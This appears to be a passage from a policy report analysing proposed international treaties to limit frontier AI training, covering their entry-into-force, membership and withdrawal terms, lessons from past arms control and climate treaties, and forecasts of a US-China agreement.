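Efforts to limit frontier AI by treaty are at an earlier stage. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals published since 2023. Most would regulate models whose training uses more than a set amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. Even supporters of a treaty disagreed about the threshold, suggesting values from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference.

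Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional" treaty that would let companies develop models above a threshold if they passed audits of the model, their security and their governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Their list of such institutes and similar bodies in early 2025 included the United Kingdom, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, but not China. The network would need a Chinese member that both the US and Chinese governments trusted before it could oversee the two leading AI powers.

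Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the race towards superintelligence, have drafted a full agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Some models available in 2025 had already exceeded that limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Members would also have to move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored facilities. This would apply to any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

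*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses much of the same wording and sets the same training limits. It differs mainly in who would run the treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends how a treaty should end but does not draft one.

| Proposal | States it needs | What happens if a state stays out | How a party leaves |
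|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China, then as many others as possible | Without either of the two, the agreement is not viable. Other outsiders lose access to AI chips and may face sanctions or, as a last resort, attack | 12 months' notice, and it must give up its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | None named as essential, but the five permanent members of the UN Security Council have reserved seats on the governing council | Outsiders face the same restrictions and threats | The same terms |
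| Finke | Assumes that all NATO members and China sign | Members press it to join, and may leave the agreement themselves if it threatens to catch up | Four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances; the agreement also has a five-year term, with a possible two-year extension |

### The missing clause

Both full drafts mention their entry into force, and the book's draft gives members 120 days from that date to move their large chip clusters into declared facilities. But neither has an article specifying which states must ratify first. Both are meant as examples for governments to rewrite, so the omission is understandable, but it still matters because the negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty also left this clause until the end and expected it to be easy.

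Under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty without an entry-into-force clause takes effect once all the states that negotiated it have consented to be bound, unless they agree otherwise. If the United States and China negotiated a text alone, only those two would need to consent. If 40 governments took part, any one of them could hold up the treaty, much as Annex 2 states have held up the test ban.

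Judging by the rest of the draft by Scher and colleagues, its entry-into-force clause would probably require both the United States and China to ratify. The two would be the first members of the treaty's Executive Council, which decides by consensus, and the notes describe both countries' membership as essential. They could deposit their instruments of ratification on the same day, as Washington and Moscow did for three earlier treaties, so that neither had to go first.

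Finke assumes a membership of NATO's 32 members and China. Suppose all 33 had to ratify before the treaty could enter into force. If each had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, as in the earlier illustration, the chance that all of them would do so is about 18 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for the United States and China alone. Finke proposes no such requirement, but the comparison is a reason to keep the number of required parties small.

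Taiwan poses a separate problem because it makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily join as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts inspections under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. The treaty could cover Taiwan's factories without Taiwan ratifying it, though Beijing would have to accept the arrangement.

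### Why other states might join or refuse

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that two states could start, but they do not think two are enough to sustain it. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, developers elsewhere would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Other countries would therefore have to join or stop developing frontier AI for some other reason.

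Both drafts try to achieve this by putting countries that stay out at a disadvantage. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or chip-making equipment. The trade restrictions in the Chemical Weapons Convention were a milder version of this approach. An AI treaty would have more leverage because so few countries can make advanced chips. But this leverage would depend on the United States and China having already joined, so it could not be used to persuade the first of them to join.

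The drafts also allow "protective actions", from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres, against any state that tries to build superintelligence, whether or not it is a member. Under both drafts, members agree not to retaliate against strikes that meet the treaty's conditions. Scher and colleagues argue that an explicit threat deters better than an implied one. The explicit threat could also lose the treaty votes in national parliaments, because a government that ratified would have to accept that other members might strike facilities on its own territory.

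The book's draft gives smaller powers more say than the agreement by Scher and colleagues does. In the Scher agreement, amendments take effect once the Executive Council agrees, so at first the United States and China could change the rules for everyone. The book's draft has a council of five permanent and ten elected members, and any party can block an amendment by voting against it. India or Brazil would probably find the book's draft easier to ratify.

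The 15-member council could order a surprise inspection by majority vote, a serious drawback for the United States and China because either could be outvoted and have to open a secret site within 24 hours. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires consensus for such inspections, so either country could refuse one on its own soil. This veto should make the agreement easier for both to ratify, but gives each less assurance that the other is complying. The draft partly makes up for this by giving inspectors permanent access to declared facilities and protecting each side's own intelligence gathering.

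### The interval before entry into force

Neither draft would limit training until it entered into force. Both drafts also treat any AI created before that date as an existing model, which its owner could keep using and train further with up to 10²³ FLOP. Developers would therefore have a strong incentive to finish their largest training runs between signature and entry into force.

A signatory that let its companies rush in this way might breach its duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, like the country in Lachs's example that enlarges its armed forces before ratifying. But that duty is largely untested. Negotiators could remove much of the incentive to rush by exempting only models created before signature, or by applying the training limits provisionally from signature.

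A fixed limit on computation would also become less strict between signature and entry into force. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of AI capability to a third each year. If ratification took 19 months, the median for universal treaties, the computation needed would fall almost sixfold. A model trained at the limit when the treaty took effect could then match one that would have needed nearly six times the limit at signature. Faster progress than estimated would weaken the limit further. The agreement's technical body could lower the limit only once the agreement was in force.

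Scher and colleagues also sketch a gradual path to their agreement, which they call hypothetical. The American and Chinese leaders would first issue a joint declaration on responsible AI development, and the two governments would begin tracking chips. They would then exchange confidential information about their most important systems every year and notify each other before large training runs. They would negotiate limits only in the third stage. Most of the early steps could be political commitments, which need no ratification. These steps could build trust and let both sides test ways of verifying a ban, but companies would remain free to train more powerful models in the meantime.

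### Terms of exit

Exit terms affect whether a treaty enters into force, because legislators consider them before approving it. In 1999, American senators' doubts about old warheads were harder to settle because the nuclear test ban was permanent.

Finke recommends a short commitment. In the first five years, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could also leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. Finke chose this period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and members should be able to respond if an outsider began to catch up. Among 86 international agreements in an earlier study, about 28 per cent had notice periods of four months or less. If no outsider could realistically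 build frontier AI, Finke would not include a withdrawal clause.

Scher and colleagues propose far stricter terms. Their agreement has no end date, and a departing member would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, remove or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. They acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal terms they readily found in past treaties. They also mention a stronger option, in which American and Chinese officials could remotely and permanently shut down each other's chips.

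Such terms would make a sudden exit much less dangerous for the remaining members. But to approve them, senators would have to accept that the United States could not lawfully leave without dismantling much of its AI industry. Finke's version would be easier to approve, but it would also be much easier to leave. A later president could give notice of withdrawal without asking the Senate, as presidents did for the ABM and INF treaties, and American companies could start training larger models four months later.

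## What separates the treaties that entered into force from those that did not

The 29 treaties counted here are SIPRI's 17 universal treaties, the nine treaties between Washington and Moscow, and the three European agreements of the 1990s. Of these, 25 entered into force. The four that did not are SALT II, START II, the adapted CFE Treaty and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The table below compares them with four that did, two quickly and two after long delays.

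| Treaty | Required parties | Outside dispute linked to it | Where approval stalled | What the most reluctant side would give up | Entered into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 3 | None | Nowhere | Tests in the atmosphere | After 2 months |
| INF Treaty | 2 | None | Nowhere | A whole class of missiles | After 6 months |
| START I | 5 | Ukraine's security | Ukraine's parliament | All nuclear weapons on its territory | After 40 months |
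| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 2 | None | The White House | Little, since both sides already observed the limit | After 16 years |
| SALT II | 2 | Soviet invasion of Afghanistan | US Senate | Little, since the limits were close to existing forces | Never |
| START II | 2 | American missile defences | Russia's parliament, then Washington | Russia's land-based missiles with several warheads | Never |
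| Adapted CFE Treaty | 30 | Russian troops in Georgia and Moldova | NATO governments | Leverage over those troops | Never |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 44 | Rivalries in South Asia and the Middle East | Nine governments | The option of testing, permanently | Never |

The two groups differ most in whether a treaty became tied to another dispute. All four treaties that failed became tied to one that their own terms could not settle. Of the four that entered into force, only START I did, and the United States and Russia settled that dispute with compensation and security assurances. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also entered into force despite a dispute over Czechoslovakia, and the Biological Weapons Convention despite one over the chemicals used in Vietnam. An outside dispute seems to delay a treaty, and to prevent it from entering into force only when nobody can offer the aggrieved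 side enough to satisfy it.

Some of this is hindsight, because people look for an outside dispute once a treaty has stalled. A treaty that takes years to ratify also has more time to run into one. The Senate might have approved SALT II if it had voted in August 1979, before the worst of the outside disputes.

Whether a treaty enters into force depends more on what a government gets in return than on how much weaponry it gives up. The INF Treaty abolished a whole class of missiles and entered into force within six months, while SALT II required very little and never did. Under the INF Treaty, the United States gave up its missiles and the Soviet Union destroyed its own in return. START II would have made Russia pay for hundreds of new missiles just to reach the permitted total.

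The eight cases cannot show whether the other two features, rivalry and domestic approval rules, affect entry into force, because all eight treaties had rivals among their required parties and needed a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. Russia's parliament can approve a treaty by simple majority, yet it held up START II for seven years, so a long delay does not require a two-thirds rule.

### The arithmetic of required parties

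If *n* states must all ratify, and each does so independently with probability *p*, the chance that all do is *pⁿ*. The table extends the earlier example, in which each state had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, to other probabilities.

| Chance that each state ratifies | 2 required | 5 required | 44 required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 64% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 10% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 1% |
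| 80% | 64% | 33% | Below 0.01% |

A treaty that 44 particular states must ratify would have an even chance of entering into force only if each were more than 98 per cent likely to ratify.

Governments watch one another, which can make the true figure higher or lower. Suppose two rivals would each almost certainly ratify once the other had, but each has only an even chance of being willing to go first. A quarter of the time neither will go first, so the chance that both ratify is at most 75 per cent, not 90. The test-ban treaty's holdouts behave roughly like this. The Soviet Union and the United States avoided the problem by habitually depositing their instruments of ratification on the same day.

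A treaty is more likely to enter into force if other states follow a leader that ratifies. If each state independently has a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them do is 77 per cent with five states and 10 per cent with 44. If only the leader decides independently, and each of the others has a 99 per cent chance of ratifying once it does, those figures rise to 91 and 62 per cent. But states will also follow a leader that refuses, as Indian commentators' relief after the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999 suggests.

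The 29 treaties fit the arithmetic loosely:

| Who had to ratify | Treaties | Entered into force |
|---|---|---|
| A set number of any states | 10 | 10 (100%) |
| Two to five particular states, with or without others | 14 | 12 (86%) |
| More than ten particular states | 5 | 3 (60%) |

The three treaties in the last row that entered into force are the original CFE Treaty, the Open Skies Treaty and the Antarctic Treaty, which all 12 of its negotiating states had to ratify. A treaty that a long list of states must ratify can evidently still enter into force when every state on the list wants it.

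Four failures are too few to establish the pattern. If they were spread at random among the 19 treaties with required parties, two or more would be in the group with long lists about 27 per cent of the time, and none would be in the first row of the table about 16 per cent of the time. A better reason than this record for keeping a list short is that each added party is another that might not ratify.

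A treaty that requires only a certain number of ratifications, without naming the states that must ratify, can also fail to enter into force. The 1925 convention on the arms trade, which is outside this count because it predates 1945, did not enter into force because governments made their ratifications conditional on one another's. Those conditions made the ratification of particular states necessary, even though the text did not require it.

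### Why negotiators accept a high threshold

Most research on thresholds concerns environmental treaties, where the worry is that states will free-ride by enjoying cleaner air without joining. In *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009) ask why governments tempted to free-ride agree to a threshold that constrains them. They model treaty-making as a three-stage game that determines both the threshold and the number of members.

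An invented example shows how the number of ratifications required for entry into force can affect whether states join. Ten states would each lose 3 by joining a treaty, and each member's participation gives each of the ten a benefit of 1. A state that joins alone loses 3 and gets back 1, so none joins, although each would have a net gain of 7 if all ten did. If the treaty takes effect only when all ten ratify, no state can benefit by staying out, so each ratifies to gain 7 rather than nothing. With a threshold of four, four states join and have a net gain of 1 each, while the six outsiders gain 4 each.

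Suppose one of the ten cares only a fifth as much about the problem as the others. It would lose 1 by joining, so it refuses. Because the treaty requires all ten, it never enters into force and nobody gains anything. With a threshold of nine, each member would have gained 6. The high threshold protects members from outsiders only if negotiators know that every required party prefers the treaty to no treaty.

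*Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2015) predicts that players who vote on the participation threshold will choose an efficient one, and it tests such predictions with economic experiments. The test ban's negotiators chose a much worse threshold. They had less information than players in a game, and some of them may have wanted India bound more than they wanted the treaty. Britain, Russia and China insisted on India's ratification even though India resembled the tenth state in the example. Voluntary moratoria already give the other holdouts much of the treaty's benefit, so they are not choosing between the treaty and nothing either.

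*Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) argues that minimum participation rules also make ratification easier when governments are unsure whether others will cooperate. A government can approve the treaty knowing that it will owe nothing unless enough others do the same. This assurance matters more in arms control than in environmental policy, because an outsider can use the members' restraint to overtake them. But fear of being overtaken also tempts negotiators to require ratification by every state that might do so, which gives each of those states a veto over the treaty's entry into force. A treaty with a low threshold takes effect early, but perhaps without the states whose weapons prompted it, as the nuclear ban did.

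### The waiver in the Treaty of Tlatelolco

The Treaty of Tlatelolco, first signed on 14 February 1967, bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean. It sets a very high threshold for entry into force but lets individual states waive it. The text, reproduced in the NUS Centre for International Law's *1967 Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America*, sets four conditions. All eligible states in the region must ratify. Outside powers with territories there must join one protocol, and all nuclear powers must join another. The members must also conclude inspection agreements with the IAEA. Any signatory can waive some or all of these conditions for itself, and the treaty then takes effect for that state.

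Mexico ratified and waived the treaty's conditions for entry into force in September 1967, according to the *Memorandum from the General Secretariat* (1995) by OPANAL, the treaty's agency. El Salvador did the same on 22 April 1968, the treaty's official date of entry into force. By 1969 eleven states had done so, enough to set up the agency. Cuba was the last of the region's 33 states to ratify, in 2002, according to OPANAL's *Contribution of the Agency for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2025), so without the waiver the treaty would have taken at least 35 years to enter into force.

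The waiver did not bring in Argentina and Brazil until 1994, though they mattered most because they had the region's most advanced nuclear programmes. Brazil ratified in January 1968 but did not waive the conditions until May 1994, so for 26 years a count of ratifications would have included it even though the treaty did not bind it. Chile ratified in 1974 and also waived the conditions only in 1994. Argentina did not ratify until that year.

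Argentina, Brazil and Chile brought the Treaty of Tlatelolco into force for themselves in 1994. OPANAL, the treaty's agency, credits their decisions mainly to amendments made in 1992, which left special inspections to the IAEA and barred OPANAL from sharing a state's reports without that state's consent. By then, Argentina and Brazil had also set up a joint system to account for their nuclear materials, and all three countries had returned to civilian rule, so the amendments may have been only the last of several causes.

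The Tlatelolco waiver clause still solved a problem that the test-ban negotiators could not. The American proposal for the test-ban treaty would have let a conference waive the remaining conditions for everyone. The Tlatelolco clause lets each state decide for itself how much risk to take, so willing states can go ahead while a wary one ratifies but waits for its rivals before being bound. A similar right could have put the test ban into force among most of its 179 ratifying states, though it would not have made the United States or China ratify.

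The Tlatelolco text also protects cautious states if a new nuclear power emerges after the treaty is in force throughout the region. A state that never waived the condition about nuclear powers can then ask to suspend the treaty for itself until the new power joins the protocol.

### Kyoto and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, the two main treaties on cutting greenhouse gases, each set two thresholds for entry into force instead of naming states that had to ratify. Kyoto's were 55 parties and 55 per cent of industrialised states' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United Nations depositary notice *Paris Agreement* (2016) gives the Paris thresholds as 55 ratifications covering an estimated 55 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions.

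A threshold based on shares can give a country a veto that the treaty text doesn't mention. The United States accounted for 36 per cent of the emissions that counted under Kyoto, according to the Sun Journal, and Russia for 17 per cent. Neither could initially block the protocol alone, because the other countries would still have had 64 per cent without the United States and 83 per cent without Russia. After President George W. Bush withdrew American support in 2001, the total could reach only 47 per cent without Russia, so Russia's ratification became necessary in practice, as UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact* explained at the time.

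The Kyoto Protocol had the 55 ratifications it needed by the end of May 2002, when the European Union and its members joined, but it could not enter into force until Russia ratified two and a half years later. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, it took effect on 16 February 2005, almost seven years after it opened for signature. Australia ratified in 2007, and the United States signed in 1998 but never ratified.

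The Paris Agreement opened for signature on 22 April 2016 and entered into force on 4 November, after 196 days. The United States and China, which together accounted for 38 per cent of emissions, ratified jointly on 3 September (Yeo 2016, *Paris Agreement on climate change to ‘enter into force’*). India and the European Union supplied most of the remaining share needed for entry into force. Russia refused to speed up its ratification, but its 8 per cent was not needed. If the two largest emitters had stayed out, Russia could have blocked this agreement too.

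The thresholds were too similar to explain on their own why Kyoto took about 13 times as long as Paris to enter into force. Kyoto set binding cuts, such as 8 per cent for the European Union and 6 per cent for Japan. Under Paris, each country chooses its own target and has no legal duty to meet it. *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*, an article in the Harvard International Review, a student magazine, argues that this freedom probably widened membership but also lets states promise little. Domestic rules also differed, since President Obama joined Paris without asking for the Senate's advice and consent. Both differences probably made Paris easier to join, but their effects cannot be separated by comparing only two treaties.

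Governments also wanted Paris in force before the American presidential election of 8 November 2016. No party could give notice of withdrawal until three years after entry into force, and leaving took another year, so a new president could not take the country out immediately. These rules delayed President Trump's withdrawal in his first term but did not prevent it, and he withdrew again in his second. The agreement survived, and the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* lists 194 of the climate convention's 198 parties as members.

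Thresholds of this kind depend on how negotiators measure each state's share. The Paris Agreement used the latest figures that countries had reported to the UN, which for China dated from 2005. China therefore counted for 20 per cent of emissions, although Yeo puts its actual share in 2014 at 27 per cent. A threshold based on computing power for AI could go out of date much faster. Negotiators can also base a threshold on funding rather than on each state's share of the problem. *Thresholds for entry into force of the Statute of the Advisory Centre*, from the UN's trade law body, UNCITRAL, includes a draft that combines a number of members with a minimum sum of promised contributions, so that the new centre would have money when it opened.

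### The record of provisional application

Provisional application lets states start applying a treaty before it meets any threshold for entry into force. It has worked well when the wait was short. In July 1992 the parties to the original CFE Treaty began applying it provisionally while they waited for the last former Soviet republics to ratify, and it entered into force that November.

Provisional application can last for decades when the obligations are easy to bear. The 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade never definitively entered into force. Its members applied it provisionally from January 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. They could keep many existing laws that conflicted with it, which made approval by their legislatures less urgent.

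Provisional application was less successful for one of the multilateral treaties that the United Nations secretariat listed for the International Law Commission. A 1994 agreement rewrote the seabed mining rules in the Convention on the Law of the Sea to meet the objections of industrialised countries. The United States applied the agreement provisionally and became a provisional member of the new seabed authority. The Senate never approved the convention, and the membership lapsed in November 1998, after four years of participation.

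A government unsure whether its rival's legislature will ratify an arms treaty would probably agree to provisionally apply only the parts that are easy to reverse, such as sharing data or pausing tests. It would probably not destroy missiles or AI chips until the treaty entered into force, because that is hard to undo.

### How thresholds vary by subject

In an undergraduate paper, Diallo coded the entry-into-force clauses of 74 multilateral treaties, counting a threshold as high if particular states or groups of states had to ratify. Only one of 21 human rights treaties had a high threshold, while all six trade treaties did. Among the 20 security treaties, nearly all those with high thresholds dealt with nuclear weapons or tests. Diallo argues that negotiators set higher thresholds when outsiders could free-ride on members or endanger them. One government's abuse of its own citizens does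 little material harm to other states, so a human rights treaty can safely start with a few members.

The explanation is plausible, but Diallo reached it after seeing the results, having expected human rights treaties to have high thresholds. The sample is small, and three of the classifications were judgement calls. SIPRI's universal treaties fit the explanation only partly. Seven of the 17 require particular states to ratify before they enter into force, and four of those seven mainly concern nuclear weapons. The 2017 ban on nuclear weapons does not fit, because any 50 states could bring it into force. Its supporters did not expect the nuclear powers to join, so requiring them to ratify would have been pointless. The threshold therefore depends on which states negotiators expect to join, as well as on the danger from states that stay out.

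### Signatures that persuade legislators

Who signs a treaty may affect whether others ratify it. Hugh-Jones, Milewicz and Ward (2016) argue that legislators and others who can block ratification at home often do not know how serious a problem is. When several well-informed governments sign, they may conclude that the issue is important and approve the treaty. The researchers modeled this formally and tested it on 126 environmental agreements. Treaties were more likely to be ratified when their signatories included countries with a lot of general knowledge or expertise in the subject.

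Well-informed countries may also choose better treaties to sign, or have more ways to persuade others to join, so the correlation does not prove that their signatures changed anyone's mind. The result also may not apply to arms control. Senators who doubted SALT II already knew that nuclear weapons were important. They doubted that the Soviet Union would comply, and the signatures of experts from other countries could do little to reassure them.

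Powerful states can also pressure other governments directly. *Distributional Conflict Between Powerful States and International Treaty Ratification* (Schneider and Urpelainen, 2013) argues that when powerful states disagree about a treaty, its opponents discourage third parties from ratifying and its supporters offer them inducements to ratify. If the United States backed an AI treaty and China opposed it, other governments would face pressure from both sides. If the two ratified together, as they did with the Paris Agreement, smaller states would have much less reason not to ratify.

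## Estimating the chance that a frontier AI treaty is adopted

States have never signed a treaty like those proposed for frontier AI, so no historical rate directly gives the chance that one will be adopted. Forecasters have estimated this chance either by dividing adoption into steps and judging each one, or by combining many people's guesses into a single figure. Since 2024, most of their estimates of the chance of an agreement between the United States and China by about 2030 have been between 5 and 26 per cent, although they disagree about what would count as an agreement.

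### Guest's estimate of 2023

In 2023, Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, made the first detailed attempt to estimate this chance. He considered an agreement between the United States, China and possibly other countries that would ban training runs likely to produce powerful AI systems with dangerous aims of their own. Inspectors and devices on AI chips would check compliance.

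Guest's estimate assumes that policymakers and the public in both countries have become so worried about extreme risks from AI that very costly measures are politically possible. It also assumes that at least ten people with a typical level of experience in AI governance are working full-time to promote the agreement. Under these conditions, he gave a 60 per cent chance that the United States and some allies would informally agree on what they wanted, and a 70 per cent chance that, if they did, they would begin serious negotiations with China. Multiplying the two gives 42 per cent, which he rounded to 40.

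Guest used "serious negotiations" to mean talks that would eventually produce an agreement unless a catastrophe came first. His 40 per cent is therefore close to the chance that an agreement is eventually signed, but it has no deadline. He did not estimate how likely the necessary alarm was, or how long governments would have after it arose.

Guest included American allies because he thought China would reject an agreement that left countries such as the United Kingdom free to build advanced AI. The main reasons for doubt were mistrust of China, the burden of the restrictions, and the possibility that one side would refuse adequate verification. He based both figures on judgement because he looked hard for data on how often states conclude the agreements they propose and found none. He was more than 90 per cent confident that nobody had published a good dataset on the question. Kreps's dataset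 might help, but only if its "proposed" agreements include texts that no state signed.

Guest had more data on how long negotiations take. He averaged the negotiation times for five groups of past agreements, giving more weight to those he thought most relevant.

| Past agreements | Weight | Mean time | Period measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaties on long-range nuclear weapons between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 years | Start of formal talks to signature |
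| First agreements on major categories of nuclear weapons (SALT I, the INF Treaty and the NPT) | 20% | 3.9 years | Start of formal talks to signature |
| Nuclear inspection agreements between richer NPT members and the IAEA | 20% | 9.4 years | Joining the NPT to entry into force of the inspection agreement |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 years | First written proposal to signature |
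| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 years | First written proposal to signature |

The weighted mean is 4.5 years. The inspection agreements (known as safeguards agreements) account for 1.9 of those years, but they are not closely comparable with the other groups. Each one carries out a treaty that the country has already joined, and its measured period ends at entry into force rather than signature. Without them, and with the other weights scaled up to 100 per cent, the mean falls to about 3.3 years. The groups also overlap, as Guest acknowledged. SALT I, for example, belongs to both of the first two.

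Guest's final guess was four years from the onset of alarm to signature, with a 90 per cent interval of two to eight years. He expected fear to make governments work faster than their predecessors, and the difficulty of verifying limits on AI to slow them a little. He had in mind a roughly lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow outcomes. If four years is its median, his figures imply the following chances:

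| Years since alarm arose | Signed, if serious negotiations take place | Signed, with a 40% chance of such negotiations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 2% |
| 3 | 25% | 10% |
| 4 | 50% | 20% |
| 8 | 95% | 38% |

Guest's numbers give only about a one in ten chance that a treaty would be signed within three years, even if the world were already alarmed and people were pushing hard for an agreement.

Guest was much more optimistic about what would happen after signature. He thought there was a 70 per cent chance that, within six months, the agreement would be fully in force or states would informally be following most of it. Only three of the 29 treaties discussed in the previous section (10 per cent) entered into force that quickly: the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the INF Treaty. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Guest because he also counted informal compliance,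 and both superpowers largely observed SALT II without ratifying it. For the same reason, his 70 per cent is not suitable as an estimate of the chance that a treaty becomes binding. Guest had also spent less time on this figure than on his others, and thought two more months' work might move it to anywhere between 40 and 80 per cent.

### What the Uppsala team concludes about AI

Andersson Sundén and colleagues give reasons to expect more difficulty after signature. They argue that a government signs mainly to show other countries that it supports a norm, which requires little of it, but ratifies only once important domestic groups accept the agreement. Persuading those groups takes longer, and the longer ratification takes, the more likely a change of government becomes.

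They see the same pattern in AI policy. Governments issued non-binding declarations on AI safety at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in 2023, and his successor rescinded it. AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and an assessment the team cites found that the companies had fulfilled 53 per cent of them on average.

The team concludes that even a well-designed agreement needs legislators and voters at home who will still support it after the next election. It advises observers to pay more attention to lobbying, changes of government and regulators' capacity than to summits. In its view, the finding that strict verification does not reduce ratification may not carry over to AI, because a company, unlike an army, can move to a country with looser rules. It notes that Meta withheld a model from the European Union and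 that dozens of firms asked the EU in 2025 to delay the AI Act.

The third lesson applies more to regional rules than to a treaty that binds both the United States and China. A company that left both countries would struggle to find enough advanced chips elsewhere, particularly if treaty members refused to export them. But companies could still lobby against ratification, and they would have more to lose from a strict limit on frontier AI than from the AI Act.

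### Forecasts from 2024 to 2026

Metaculus, a forecasting website that combines its users' predictions, has a question titled *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty*, which covers treaties that control or monitor AI development. A treaty that only monitored AI would count, although it would not be a frontier AI treaty in the sense used here. By August 2025, Metaculus also had a question on whether the two countries would sign such a treaty.

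| Outcome | Date of forecast | Before 2030 | Before 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries are party to a treaty | October 2024 | 20% | 30% |
| Both countries are party to a treaty | August 2025 | 16% | 25% |
| Both countries have signed a treaty | August 2025 | 26% | 40% |

In August 2025, forecasters put the chance of both countries being party to a treaty at about 62 per cent of the chance of their signing one, for both deadlines. Taken literally, this implies that about three in five signed treaties would bind both countries by the deadline. The ratio is only a rough guide, because few people had answered the question about signing, and they may not have been the same people who answered the question about being party.

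A narrower Metaculus question is whether the two countries will reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029. In June 2026 the forecast was 9 per cent. The question's title does not require a treaty, so the chance of a ratified treaty by then should be lower.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario describing what the group thinks governments should do. In it, the United States and China make a verified deal to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of within a few years. The group puts the chance of this plan or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) podcast interview with its director, Daniel Kokotajlo. He imagines hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact, as American and Soviet staff were during the Second World War, rather than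 one big treaty after which talks end. The 5 to 20 per cent therefore includes some outcomes that are not treaties.

Foreign policy specialists are pessimistic about global rules for AI. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report a survey that the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, carried out between April and June 2026. Respondents rated how coherent they expected AI governance to be in 2035, on a scale where 100 meant that all major countries followed common, enforced rules. The mean score was 32, and more than 80 per cent of respondents gave a score below 50. Respondents most often named a deal between the United States and China as the most likely catalyst for a binding multilateral agreement. Only 3 per cent lived in East Asia or the Pacific, so the survey is mostly evidence of what North Americans expect.

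When President Trump hosted Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up what the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments would discuss risks and benefits, meet again by November, and create a channel for reporting AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). But the summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The talks were still due on 17 November, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*). The two countries are near the start of the gradual path to limits that Scher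 and colleagues sketch.

### The adoption link as a product

A forecaster can make the assumptions behind such figures explicit by dividing the adoption link into four steps:

P(adoption) = P(*S*) × P(*W* | *S*) × P(*B* | *S*, *W*) × P(*R* | *S*, *W*, *B*).

*S* means that the United States and China sign a treaty by a given deadline, *W* that Washington approves it, *B* that Beijing ratifies it, and *R* that any remaining conditions for entry into force are met. The vertical bar means "given that", so each probability after the first assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded.

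Suppose, for illustration, that the deadline for signature is the end of 2030 and the four probabilities are 0.20, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.95. Their product is 0.128, or about 13 per cent.

The first input is the most important and the hardest to estimate. The United States and China have had diplomatic relations since 1979 and have never concluded a bilateral treaty limiting weapons. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard formula for estimating the chance of an event that has not yet happened. After *n* years without the event, the rule gives a chance of *k* / (*n* + *k* + 1) that it happens at least once in the next *k* years. With *n* = 47 and *k* = 4, that is about 8 per cent.

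Counting multilateral treaties gives a higher figure. Since 1979 both countries have signed three of the treaties on SIPRI's universal list: the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. At that rate, the chance of at least one more in four years would be about 23 per cent. But they have signed none since 1996, and the 23 per cent covers a treaty on any weapon, not just AI. Setting the input at 0.20 therefore already assumes that concern about AI will make an agreement much more likely than usual.

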